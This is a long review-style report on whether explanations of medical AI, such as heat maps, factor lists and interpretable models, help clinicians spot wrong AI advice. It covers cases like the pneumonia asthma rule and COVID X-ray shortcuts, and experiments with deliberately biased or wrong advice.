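For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest rather than the margins of the image. They then tested how well this measure separated right flags from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. At the training hospital, the measure scored 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The network's own confidence, which does not explain its flags, scored between 0.61 and 0.69 across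 the sites. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence and was tuned at the training hospital never raised its score by more than about 0.01.

In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps carried some information (0.62), but the relationship had reversed. At the training hospital, flags with well-centred maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were more often right. A doctor who had learned from experience to read the maps at one hospital could be misled at the other. In Hanoi, discarding the half of the flags with the lowest confidence cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while discarding the half with the most scattered maps cut it only to 50%.

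In a convolutional network like the one here, the score for a finding is, apart from a constant, the average of its class activation map, the grid from which Grad-CAM starts. A high score therefore always comes with a hot map, whether or not the disease is present. The map is faithful to the model by construction, but for the same reason it can't provide an independent check on the model's score.

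Checking whether a heat map concentrates on the chest is a crude test, and a radiologist might notice errors it misses, such as heat over the wrong lobe of the lung. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, though, heat maps improved clinicians' impressions of the AI more clearly than their decisions.

### Hazards that researchers caught by looking

Looking inside a model has exposed serious faults before it reached patients. In the most famous case, a mid-1990s project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But another model in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, produced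 the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but not what else might be wrong, so they shelved the neural networks and chose logistic regression for the planned trial.

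The project's researchers found the problem before any trial, without help from bedside clinicians. They read a separate, interpretable model and drew an inference about the neural network, rather than using an explanation of the network itself. The case is therefore good evidence for building an interpretable model during development, but it provides no evidence for adding explanations to a black box.

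The rules did not reveal everything either. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. That model also treated chest pain and chronic lung disease as protective, probably because those patients got faster or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, adds heart disease to the list and notes that the 1990s rules mentioned neither heart disease nor chest pain.

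The COVID-19 case is better evidence for post hoc explanations. Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington rebuilt and audited hundreds of versions (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps helped to show why, because some of the areas they highlighted were text labels, arrows and the corners of the image instead of the lungs. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the X-rays with COVID-19 often came from one collection and those without it from another, so a network could score well just by recognising the collection.

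DeGrave and Janizek tested the maps. They swapped the text labels between pairs of images and found that the models' performance depended on the labels. They also used a second network to make healthy X-rays look infected and infected ones look healthy, and the original models usually misclassified the altered images. A hospital would need this kind of check before relying on a map.

The two lead auditors were medical students who were also taking doctorates in computer science, and they worked with thousands of images and no patients waiting. Janizek warned that a system can seem to behave well if you look at only a handful of X-rays, and a radiologist at work sees one at a time. DeGrave also thought that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", so the audit probably prevented little direct harm. The drop in accuracy on outside images was itself a warning, and anyone could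 have seen it without a saliency map. The maps revealed the cause, which gave some idea of how to collect better data.

### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks trying to explain black boxes is a mistake when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box redundant, an argument Afroogh and colleagues later took up. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

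Agreement isn't enough either, because a stand-in can reach the same answers in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race could match the scores even if COMPAS never used it. The pneumonia researchers made a similar assumption, that the neural networks shared the asthma rule, though in their case it only made them more careful.

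Rudin objects to saliency maps for a different reason. They show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a photograph might show a husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. A readable score also lets a clinician with information the model lacks, like the nurse with the inhaler, adjust the result properly. If the score simply adds points, subtracting the points for pulse gives the right answer, which the SHAP values above couldn't guarantee.

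This would matter less if interpretable models were much worse at predicting, because using them would then lead to more missed diagnoses. Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference in performance when the data are structured, meaning a table of meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure. People who can read a model can also find and fix faults in the data, which may make up for any small loss.

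Caruana and colleagues' results support this for tabular records. Their readable model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. On the pneumonia data its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a standard opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. It tied with the best opaque method at 0.783 in predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The earlier sepsis evidence doesn't contradict this, because machine learning was compared there with scores that nurses add up on paper, a much simpler kind of readable model. But the size of the gap depends on the data. On the other pneumonia dataset, logistic regression trailed the neural networks by 0.09, and Caruana and colleagues don't report whether their newer model would have closed that gap.

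These models become harder to read as they improve. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. The pneumonia model has 56 curves and charts, and the readmission data have thousands of inputs. A doctor could look up any single term, such as asthma, and correct it, but couldn't hold the whole calculation in mind.

Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them, but argues that developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. *MedicalPatchNet* is an attempt to do this for chest X-rays, with a network that works patch by patch so that the heat map comes from the prediction itself. The map therefore shows faithfully which patches counted, but not why they did. A radiologist checking the reasoning would have much the same problem as with the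 husky and the flute.

Text is even harder to handle with a readable model. One that counts words, for example, would treat "asthma, not pneumonia" and "pneumonia, not asthma" as the same note. A language model can at least write out reasons for its answer, although those reasons also need testing for faithfulness. No readable model drafts summaries or proposes possible diagnoses nearly as well as a language model, so requiring one would in effect ban the tool for those tasks.

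## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

In experiments so far, the usual explanations (heat maps and lists of influential factors) have rarely helped clinicians reject wrong AI advice. Researchers have tested this since 2019 by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice from an AI, or from something they described as an AI. In some experiments, people who saw more explanation did slightly worse. Exceptions include a fairly large gain for radiologists looking for lung lesions and a few small studies in which the explanation made doctors weigh alternatives.

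A clean test must give clinicians both right and wrong advice, each with and without an explanation. Several well-known experiments include only some of these four combinations, so they test something slightly different.

### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan included all four in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each to be a cause. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that each participant saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary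 colleague.

Three of the six AI cases used predictions from a standard model, and the other three used predictions from a model the researchers had biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the work, gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia if the patient was 80 or over. About half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

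Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps therefore prevented about a fifth of the loss, but this may be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment more or less rules out that heat maps prevent the whole loss, but they could still prevent a useful part of it.

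This result is a problem for the argument that explanations make patients safer, because the heat maps contained a clue that the model was wrong. Malcom and Smith say the maps highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who worked out what the map meant could have discounted the pneumonia score. But a bright patch over a bone doesn't make it obvious that the model is guessing the patient's age, and a busy clinician might take it for noise. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies.

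The experiment made the bias harder to spot than it might be in a hospital, because each clinician saw only three cases from the biased model. Someone who used it for a month might notice, with or without a heat map, that it diagnosed pneumonia in every 85-year-old. On the other hand, the clinicians weren't tired or caring for other patients at the time.

### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that compared several kinds of explanation. In 2019 the researchers recruited 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, and asked them to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without AI and twelve with a recommendation. Two in three recommendations were right. The researchers made up the recommendations instead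 of using a real model.

Five experienced specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without AI. The table gives their scores with AI for four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
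|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a sentence saying that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four factors from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The list of factors is the closest to what most clinical AI displays, and it did worst when the recommendation was wrong. Of the four scores in the right-hand column, only this one was significantly below the score without AI. However, wrong advice scored 0.262 with the list and 0.298 with no explanation, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. It is therefore safer to conclude that the wrong advice did harm and the list didn't prevent it than that the list made the advice more persuasive, though the researchers do warn that simple explanations may have this effect.

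Clinicians handled wrong advice best when the explanation was a rule of thumb. This could easily be chance too, but there is a plausible reason for it. A psychiatrist can check the recommendation against a rule such as "prefer a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia". A list of factors shows only what went into the recommendation, and the same factors could be listed for a good drug or a bad one.

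The experiment is a fairly weak test of over-reliance because the clinicians didn't rely on this AI much. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 on its own, but clinicians scored 0.356 with its help, almost exactly what they scored without it. Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that nobody could learn how reliable "the AI" was, whereas people in a hospital do learn this.

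Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those with no familiarity. But clinicians with greater familiarity scored slightly lower, so rejecting advice wasn't a sign of skill.

### Arrows and boxes on chest X-rays

Wrong advice makes clinicians much less accurate, even when it comes without an explanation. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some of the doctors that an AI had produced them.

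Among the radiologists, 28% got the diagnosis wrong both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% got it right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, but we can't tell how many because nobody read the X-rays without advice. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience or attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often.

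*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, tested explanations by marking the location of the suggested problem on some of the X-rays. The marks improved the accuracy of non-radiologists by 5.7% and that of radiologists by 3.4%, though the gain for radiologists wasn't statistically significant. All the advice was correct, so in the formula given earlier, the experiment measured r, how often clinicians are right when the AI is right, but not s, how often they are right when it is wrong. It therefore doesn't show whether a mark on an unbroken rib would help a doctor see that nothing is there or make a harmless shadow look like a fracture.

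In a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each received six right AI suggestions and two wrong ones. They looked at each X-ray, then saw the AI's suggestion with either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the suggested disease. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that the form of an explanation matters.

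When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors made the wrong diagnosis about three in four times with either type of explanation, even though they had already seen the X-ray themselves. Doctors shown boxes were right 23.6% of the time, and doctors shown example images were right 26.1% of the time. When the advice was right, those figures were 92.8% and 85.3%.

The gap between 23.6% and 26.1% is too small to interpret. A rough calculation, treating every answer as independent, puts the true difference between about 11 points in favour of the example images and 6 points in favour of the boxes. The experiment also had no group that received unexplained advice, so it only compares the two explanations with each other. Doctors who saw boxes agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes seem to have worked partly by leading doctors to check less.

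### Do doctors use the explanation at all?

Explanations may have little effect in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

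On average, the AI's suggestion moved the fluid prescription by 90 ml an hour without the explanation, a list of variables, and by 85 ml with it. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount in both cases. The doctors spent about as long on each patient with or without an explanation. Several said the listed variables made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely, which is a problem for the many studies that only ask clinicians what they think.

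Nagendran and colleagues couldn't count right and wrong decisions because experts don't agree on the best doses for sepsis, the condition this AI was built for. Later experiments dealt with this by using advice that doctors would recognise as unsafe. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), the same group put doctors in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Summarising the results, Ud Din and colleagues say that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If explanations are a safety check, doctors should be looking at them most in those cases.

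A similar simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), suggests that doctors pay a lot of attention to the advice itself. In 105 of 228 trials, they changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion. Doctors whose own first dose was unusual weren't significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion.

The newest intensive care experiment is more encouraging about doctors, but not about explanations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients and found that it did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave its advice on six complex decisions to 228 American critical care physicians. Doctors who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared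 with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, did so only 42.9% of the time.

Sivaraman and colleagues think a blunt recommendation helped because it made doctors reconsider their own assessment. A doctor who disagrees with a specific dose has a definite recommendation to argue against. But all the doctors got some advice, so it isn't clear that they did better than they would have without it.

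### Insulin doses with nonsense reasons

Researchers in China reversed the usual test by giving doctors bad explanations of an AI's ordinary advice. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied an AI that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and its explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's recommended dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The total improvement was statistically significant, but the part that came from adding the explanation wasn't.

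The researchers then shuffled the reasons for ten cases so that the explanations contradicted medical knowledge, but kept the AI's recommended dose the same. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior doctors. This is evidence that at least some doctors read explanations and react to them. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect lower confidence rather than lower accuracy.

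The safety case for interpretable models relies on doctors becoming suspicious when the reasons are absurd. The doctors did so here, but the advice was no worse than before, so their suspicion was as likely to make them reject a good dose as a bad one. The most important test for safety would pair a dangerous dose with an explanation that truthfully shows why it is dangerous. He and colleagues didn't run that test.

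How the researchers built the explanations is more worrying. They used a relative of SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of inputs, and some of its output looked medically wrong. For one patient, the doctors had halved the insulin before lunch, and the blood sugar after lunch had then risen. According to the explanation, this combination pushed the next recommended dose down, when it should have pushed it up. The researchers then added medical knowledge as a constraint on the explanations, and in the corrected version the combination pushed the dose up. Across 40 cases, the overlap between the explanations' top ten factors and those experts would choose rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

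The constraint changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the original method had misdescribed the model, the correction may have made the explanation more faithful. But if the model really was treating a rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the correction hid a dangerous fault from the people who were supposed to catch it. Experts' agreement with the explanation doesn't show which of these happened. If explanations always sound medically sensible, clinicians can't use them to detect a faulty model.

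### Where explanations did help

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those using an explained AI had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those using a black-box AI. The 4.7-point gain was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

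Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of diseased lungs that a radiologist flags and the share of healthy lungs that they clear. Both groups found disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that is the share of diseased lungs flagged, the share of healthy lungs cleared must have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations therefore seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not catch disease that the AI missed. This makes sense, because a radiologist who can see which spot the AI flagged can examine it and decide that it is a blood vessel, but the explanation won't show a lesion that the AI overlooked.

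*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied AI that works out how far a cancer has spread. It reports from interviews that one kind of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but didn't let them check the logic that turned the lesions into a cancer stage. Explanations may mainly help with errors that a specialist can verify by looking.

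Another positive result comes from sleep medicine, where specialists diagnose some disorders by marking brief awakenings in a night's recordings of brain activity and other signals. The work is slow, and experts often disagree about it. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professionals to mark awakenings by hand, with a black-box AI, and with a transparent version that showed which signals led to each detection. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or only afterwards, to check their work. Transparent help used as a check gave a median performance about 30% better than black-box help in finding individual awakenings.

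Only eight people took part, and the comparison favours the AI in one respect, because the researchers took the correct answers from the same clinical standard they had used to train it. The transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence and decision threshold, so the gain may not have come from the reasons. The timing of the help may also matter, because doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can use it to look for their own mistakes instead of having to look for the AI's. The professionals mostly preferred to have help from the start, which was faster.

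### How many studies tested wrong advice?

These experiments are more careful than most. The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 imaging studies up to November 2025. The table shows the results for outcomes the studies measured directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
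| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for care | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions with explanations. Some studies compared explained AI with unexplained AI, but others compared it with no AI at all, and those studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI. One of the review's examples of a positive result is a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The AI's prediction alone raised it to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it another 0.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made because of the map were wrong.

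The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Higher trust, which 24 of 33 studies reported, is desirable only if the AI is reliable.

Only six of the 51 studies set out to measure safety, and not all of those deliberately showed clinicians wrong advice. Some compared more and less detailed explanations, or separated the results for the AI's right and wrong answers afterwards. The six studies together involved at most 86 clinicians. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. In another, where 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In a third, explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

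The reviewers excluded one larger experiment because its designers had drawn the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numbers reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions.

A study that doesn't focus on wrong advice misses most of what a regulator would want to know, and it misses more as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and 100 clinicians read 20 cases each, half of them with explanations. Only 100 of the 2,000 decisions involve wrong advice, 50 in each group. If clinicians normally catch about half of the AI's errors, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 20 percentage points either way. Even if explanations reduced the share of errors caught from 50% to 35%, the study would probably report no significant effect.

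Total accuracy would also fall by only three-quarters of a point, which a small gain on the other 95% of cases would more than offset. Yet in a hospital system that used the AI for 100,000 cases, clinicians would let through 750 more AI errors. This is why the better experiments show clinicians far more wrong advice than they would meet at work. But seeing so many errors may make clinicians more suspicious than usual, so their catch rates in real use could be lower than the experiments suggest.

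### Making doctors compare, or hiding the advice

Both of the positive safety results in the review came from designs meant to slow doctors down. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases to compare with the patient's, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. This avoids a problem in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, where all the similar images supported the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Federico Cabitza led both studies, and both were small, so another group ought to repeat them before anyone bases a rule on them. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) found that the format of a language model's explanation also changed how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

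An AI can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, as COMPOSER does to some extent when it marks a patient as indeterminate. The Michigan group tested this approach with a new set of 259 clinicians and real cases of respiratory failure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in cases the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Showing other clinicians a message that the model was deferring to them on that diagnosis restored part of the lost accuracy.

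Clinicians who got the message also failed to treat significantly more of the patients who needed treatment, especially if they had never used AI in their own practice. They had all ticked a box confirming that the lack of a prediction didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some of them still took it as a hint that the patient didn't have pneumonia.

The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones, whereas a real system would have to guess which were wrong. Even so, hiding the errors didn't return clinicians' performance to what it would have been without the AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment, so a gain in accuracy could still leave some of them worse off.

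## Do explanations make clinicians' trust match the AI's reliability?

Explanations often make clinicians trust an AI more, but there is little evidence that they make clinicians trust its advice more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. A reassuring explanation can raise trust in all of the AI's advice, including wrong advice.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment with dermatologists and calls reliance appropriate when a doctor's use of the AI's advice matches the accuracy of that advice.

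### Measuring calibration

Some researchers ask clinicians how confident they are in each decision and compare the answers with how often the decisions were right. A doctor who is 90% sure of each of 100 diagnoses, and right about 70 of them, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The correlation between confidence and accuracy instead measures whether the doctor is surer of the diagnoses that turn out to be right. A doctor could be too sure of every diagnosis and still have a good sense of which ones are more likely to be wrong.

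In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using diagnostic software were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Their confidence was not related to whether the software was right.

Other researchers compare how often clinicians accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. The wider the gap, the better they are at telling the two apart. A complication is that a doctor who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone, so some experiments record a first answer and count only changes of mind. For doses, researchers can calculate the weight a doctor gives the advice:

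weight on advice = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 500 ml of fluid, the AI recommends 1,000 ml, and the doctor settles on 700 ml, the weight is 0.4.

A third approach is to compare how much clinicians say they trust an AI with how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. That is a correlation of at most about 0.5, so questionnaires predict reliance only partly.

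Trust can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a radiologist gives yes-or-no answers on 100 scans with an AI that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's estimate of how often the AI is right | 75% | 95% |
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct final answers | 76 | 76 |

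The number of correct answers hasn't changed, but the radiologist used to accept right advice twice as often as wrong advice and now accepts both at nearly the same rate. The radiologist also used to underestimate the AI's accuracy by 5 points and now overestimates it by 15.

### What the reviews found

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of medical AI, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, some of which used more than one method, 41 asked clinicians to rate their trust, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only six measured calibration. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature can't show how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their actual reliance on AI.

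Interviews have the same limitation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three kinds of explanation for the same prediction about one patient. Most preferred SHAP because they found its chart intuitive. But with only one prediction, the interviews can't show whether SHAP would help anyone notice a bad prediction.

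Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could increase or decrease it in two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two doctors. None tried to assess how much trust the AI deserved, so a rise in trust could have been good or bad.

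Two of the ten studies, by the same team, suggest why explanations don't help more. In the first, doctors and pharmacists in cancer care often skipped explanations that seemed irrelevant or slowed them down. Others misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In the second, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

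*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful review for this question. It covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Clinicians often couldn't reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and wrong advice usually made their decisions worse. However, in two studies they agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and in two others experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

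Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that tested this, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. They raised trust or similar attitudes in four of ten studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. These trust results are much less favourable than those in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, where most studies found higher trust. That review covered only imaging, and most of its studies were very small, so either the subject or the study size may explain the difference.

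A fall in trust can be a good result. In two studies, explanations lowered trust or understanding when the advice was wrong, which roughly fits the safety argument. But in three others, explanations were more likely to harm clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so it is often hard to tell why an explanation helped or didn't. The review also isn't entirely separate evidence, because it includes some of the experiments already described, such as the one by Jabbour and colleagues.

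### Explanations that dermatologists liked

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that explains its diagnoses as a dermatologist would. They trained it on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion. The features it gives as reasons therefore determine its diagnosis, although nobody can follow how the network detects each one.

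In one study, 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, its reasons in words and outlines of the relevant areas. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The last increase was not statistically significant, but when the explanations were added, trust rose by 17.5% and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%.

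Adding the explanations also raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% overall, and from 63.0% to 67.9% when it was wrong. The AI was right about 81% of the time in its own testing. If it was equally accurate here, agreement with its correct advice rose by about two points, from about 80% to 82%, compared with about five points for its wrong advice. The confidence interval for the five-point rise runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the explanations may not have made calibration worse, but there is no sign that they improved it.

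The clinicians trusted a diagnosis much more when they agreed with it, giving it an average trust score of 7.55, compared with 4.80 when they didn't. This is sensible if clinicians are usually right, but it means they trust the AI less in the cases where it could correct their mistakes.

The order of the experiment may also partly explain the confidence result. Clinicians always got the explanations last, for images they had already diagnosed, and people may be more confident about an image the second time they see it.

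Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got more positive results for accuracy when they tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant increase. The researchers suggest that the results may differ from those in 2024 because the new AI was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists didn't also have to rate their trust and confidence.

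The gain was 3.2 points among the 51 dermatologists whose eye movements were tracked with a webcam. It was 2.3 points, and not significant, among the 25 who used a more precise tracker, though a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. The dermatologists again saw the images first without explanations and then with them.

Because the dermatologists didn't rate their trust, the study can't show whether it became better calibrated, but the eye tracking gives a hint. With or without explanations, dermatologists looked more closely at an image when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, they averaged 19.6 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. In cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two rounds.

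### Accepting half a recommendation

Doctors can accept some parts of a treatment recommendation and reject others, so their reliance on it is harder to count than their reliance on a yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this with 24 intensive care clinicians and an AI that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Its developers had trained it on past patients' records to choose the treatments most likely to prevent death. The researchers deliberately chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what clinicians had usually done in similar situations.

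Each clinician treated one patient without AI and the others with different versions of the advice. One version had text only, one added a chart of the five variables that mattered most, and one showed how often clinicians had chosen each alternative. The clinicians rated the AI with the chart 0.83 points more useful than the AI with text alone on a seven-point scale, and said it did more for their confidence. But their decisions fully matched the AI's about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

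The researchers recorded the clinicians thinking aloud and found four patterns. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three either accepted or rejected each recommendation whole. Twelve negotiated, which could mean giving the fluids but not the vasopressor, or agreeing with the treatment but changing the dose. One clinician who would have tried fluids followed the AI's recommendation of a vasopressor, saying "I think it's a coin toss anyway".

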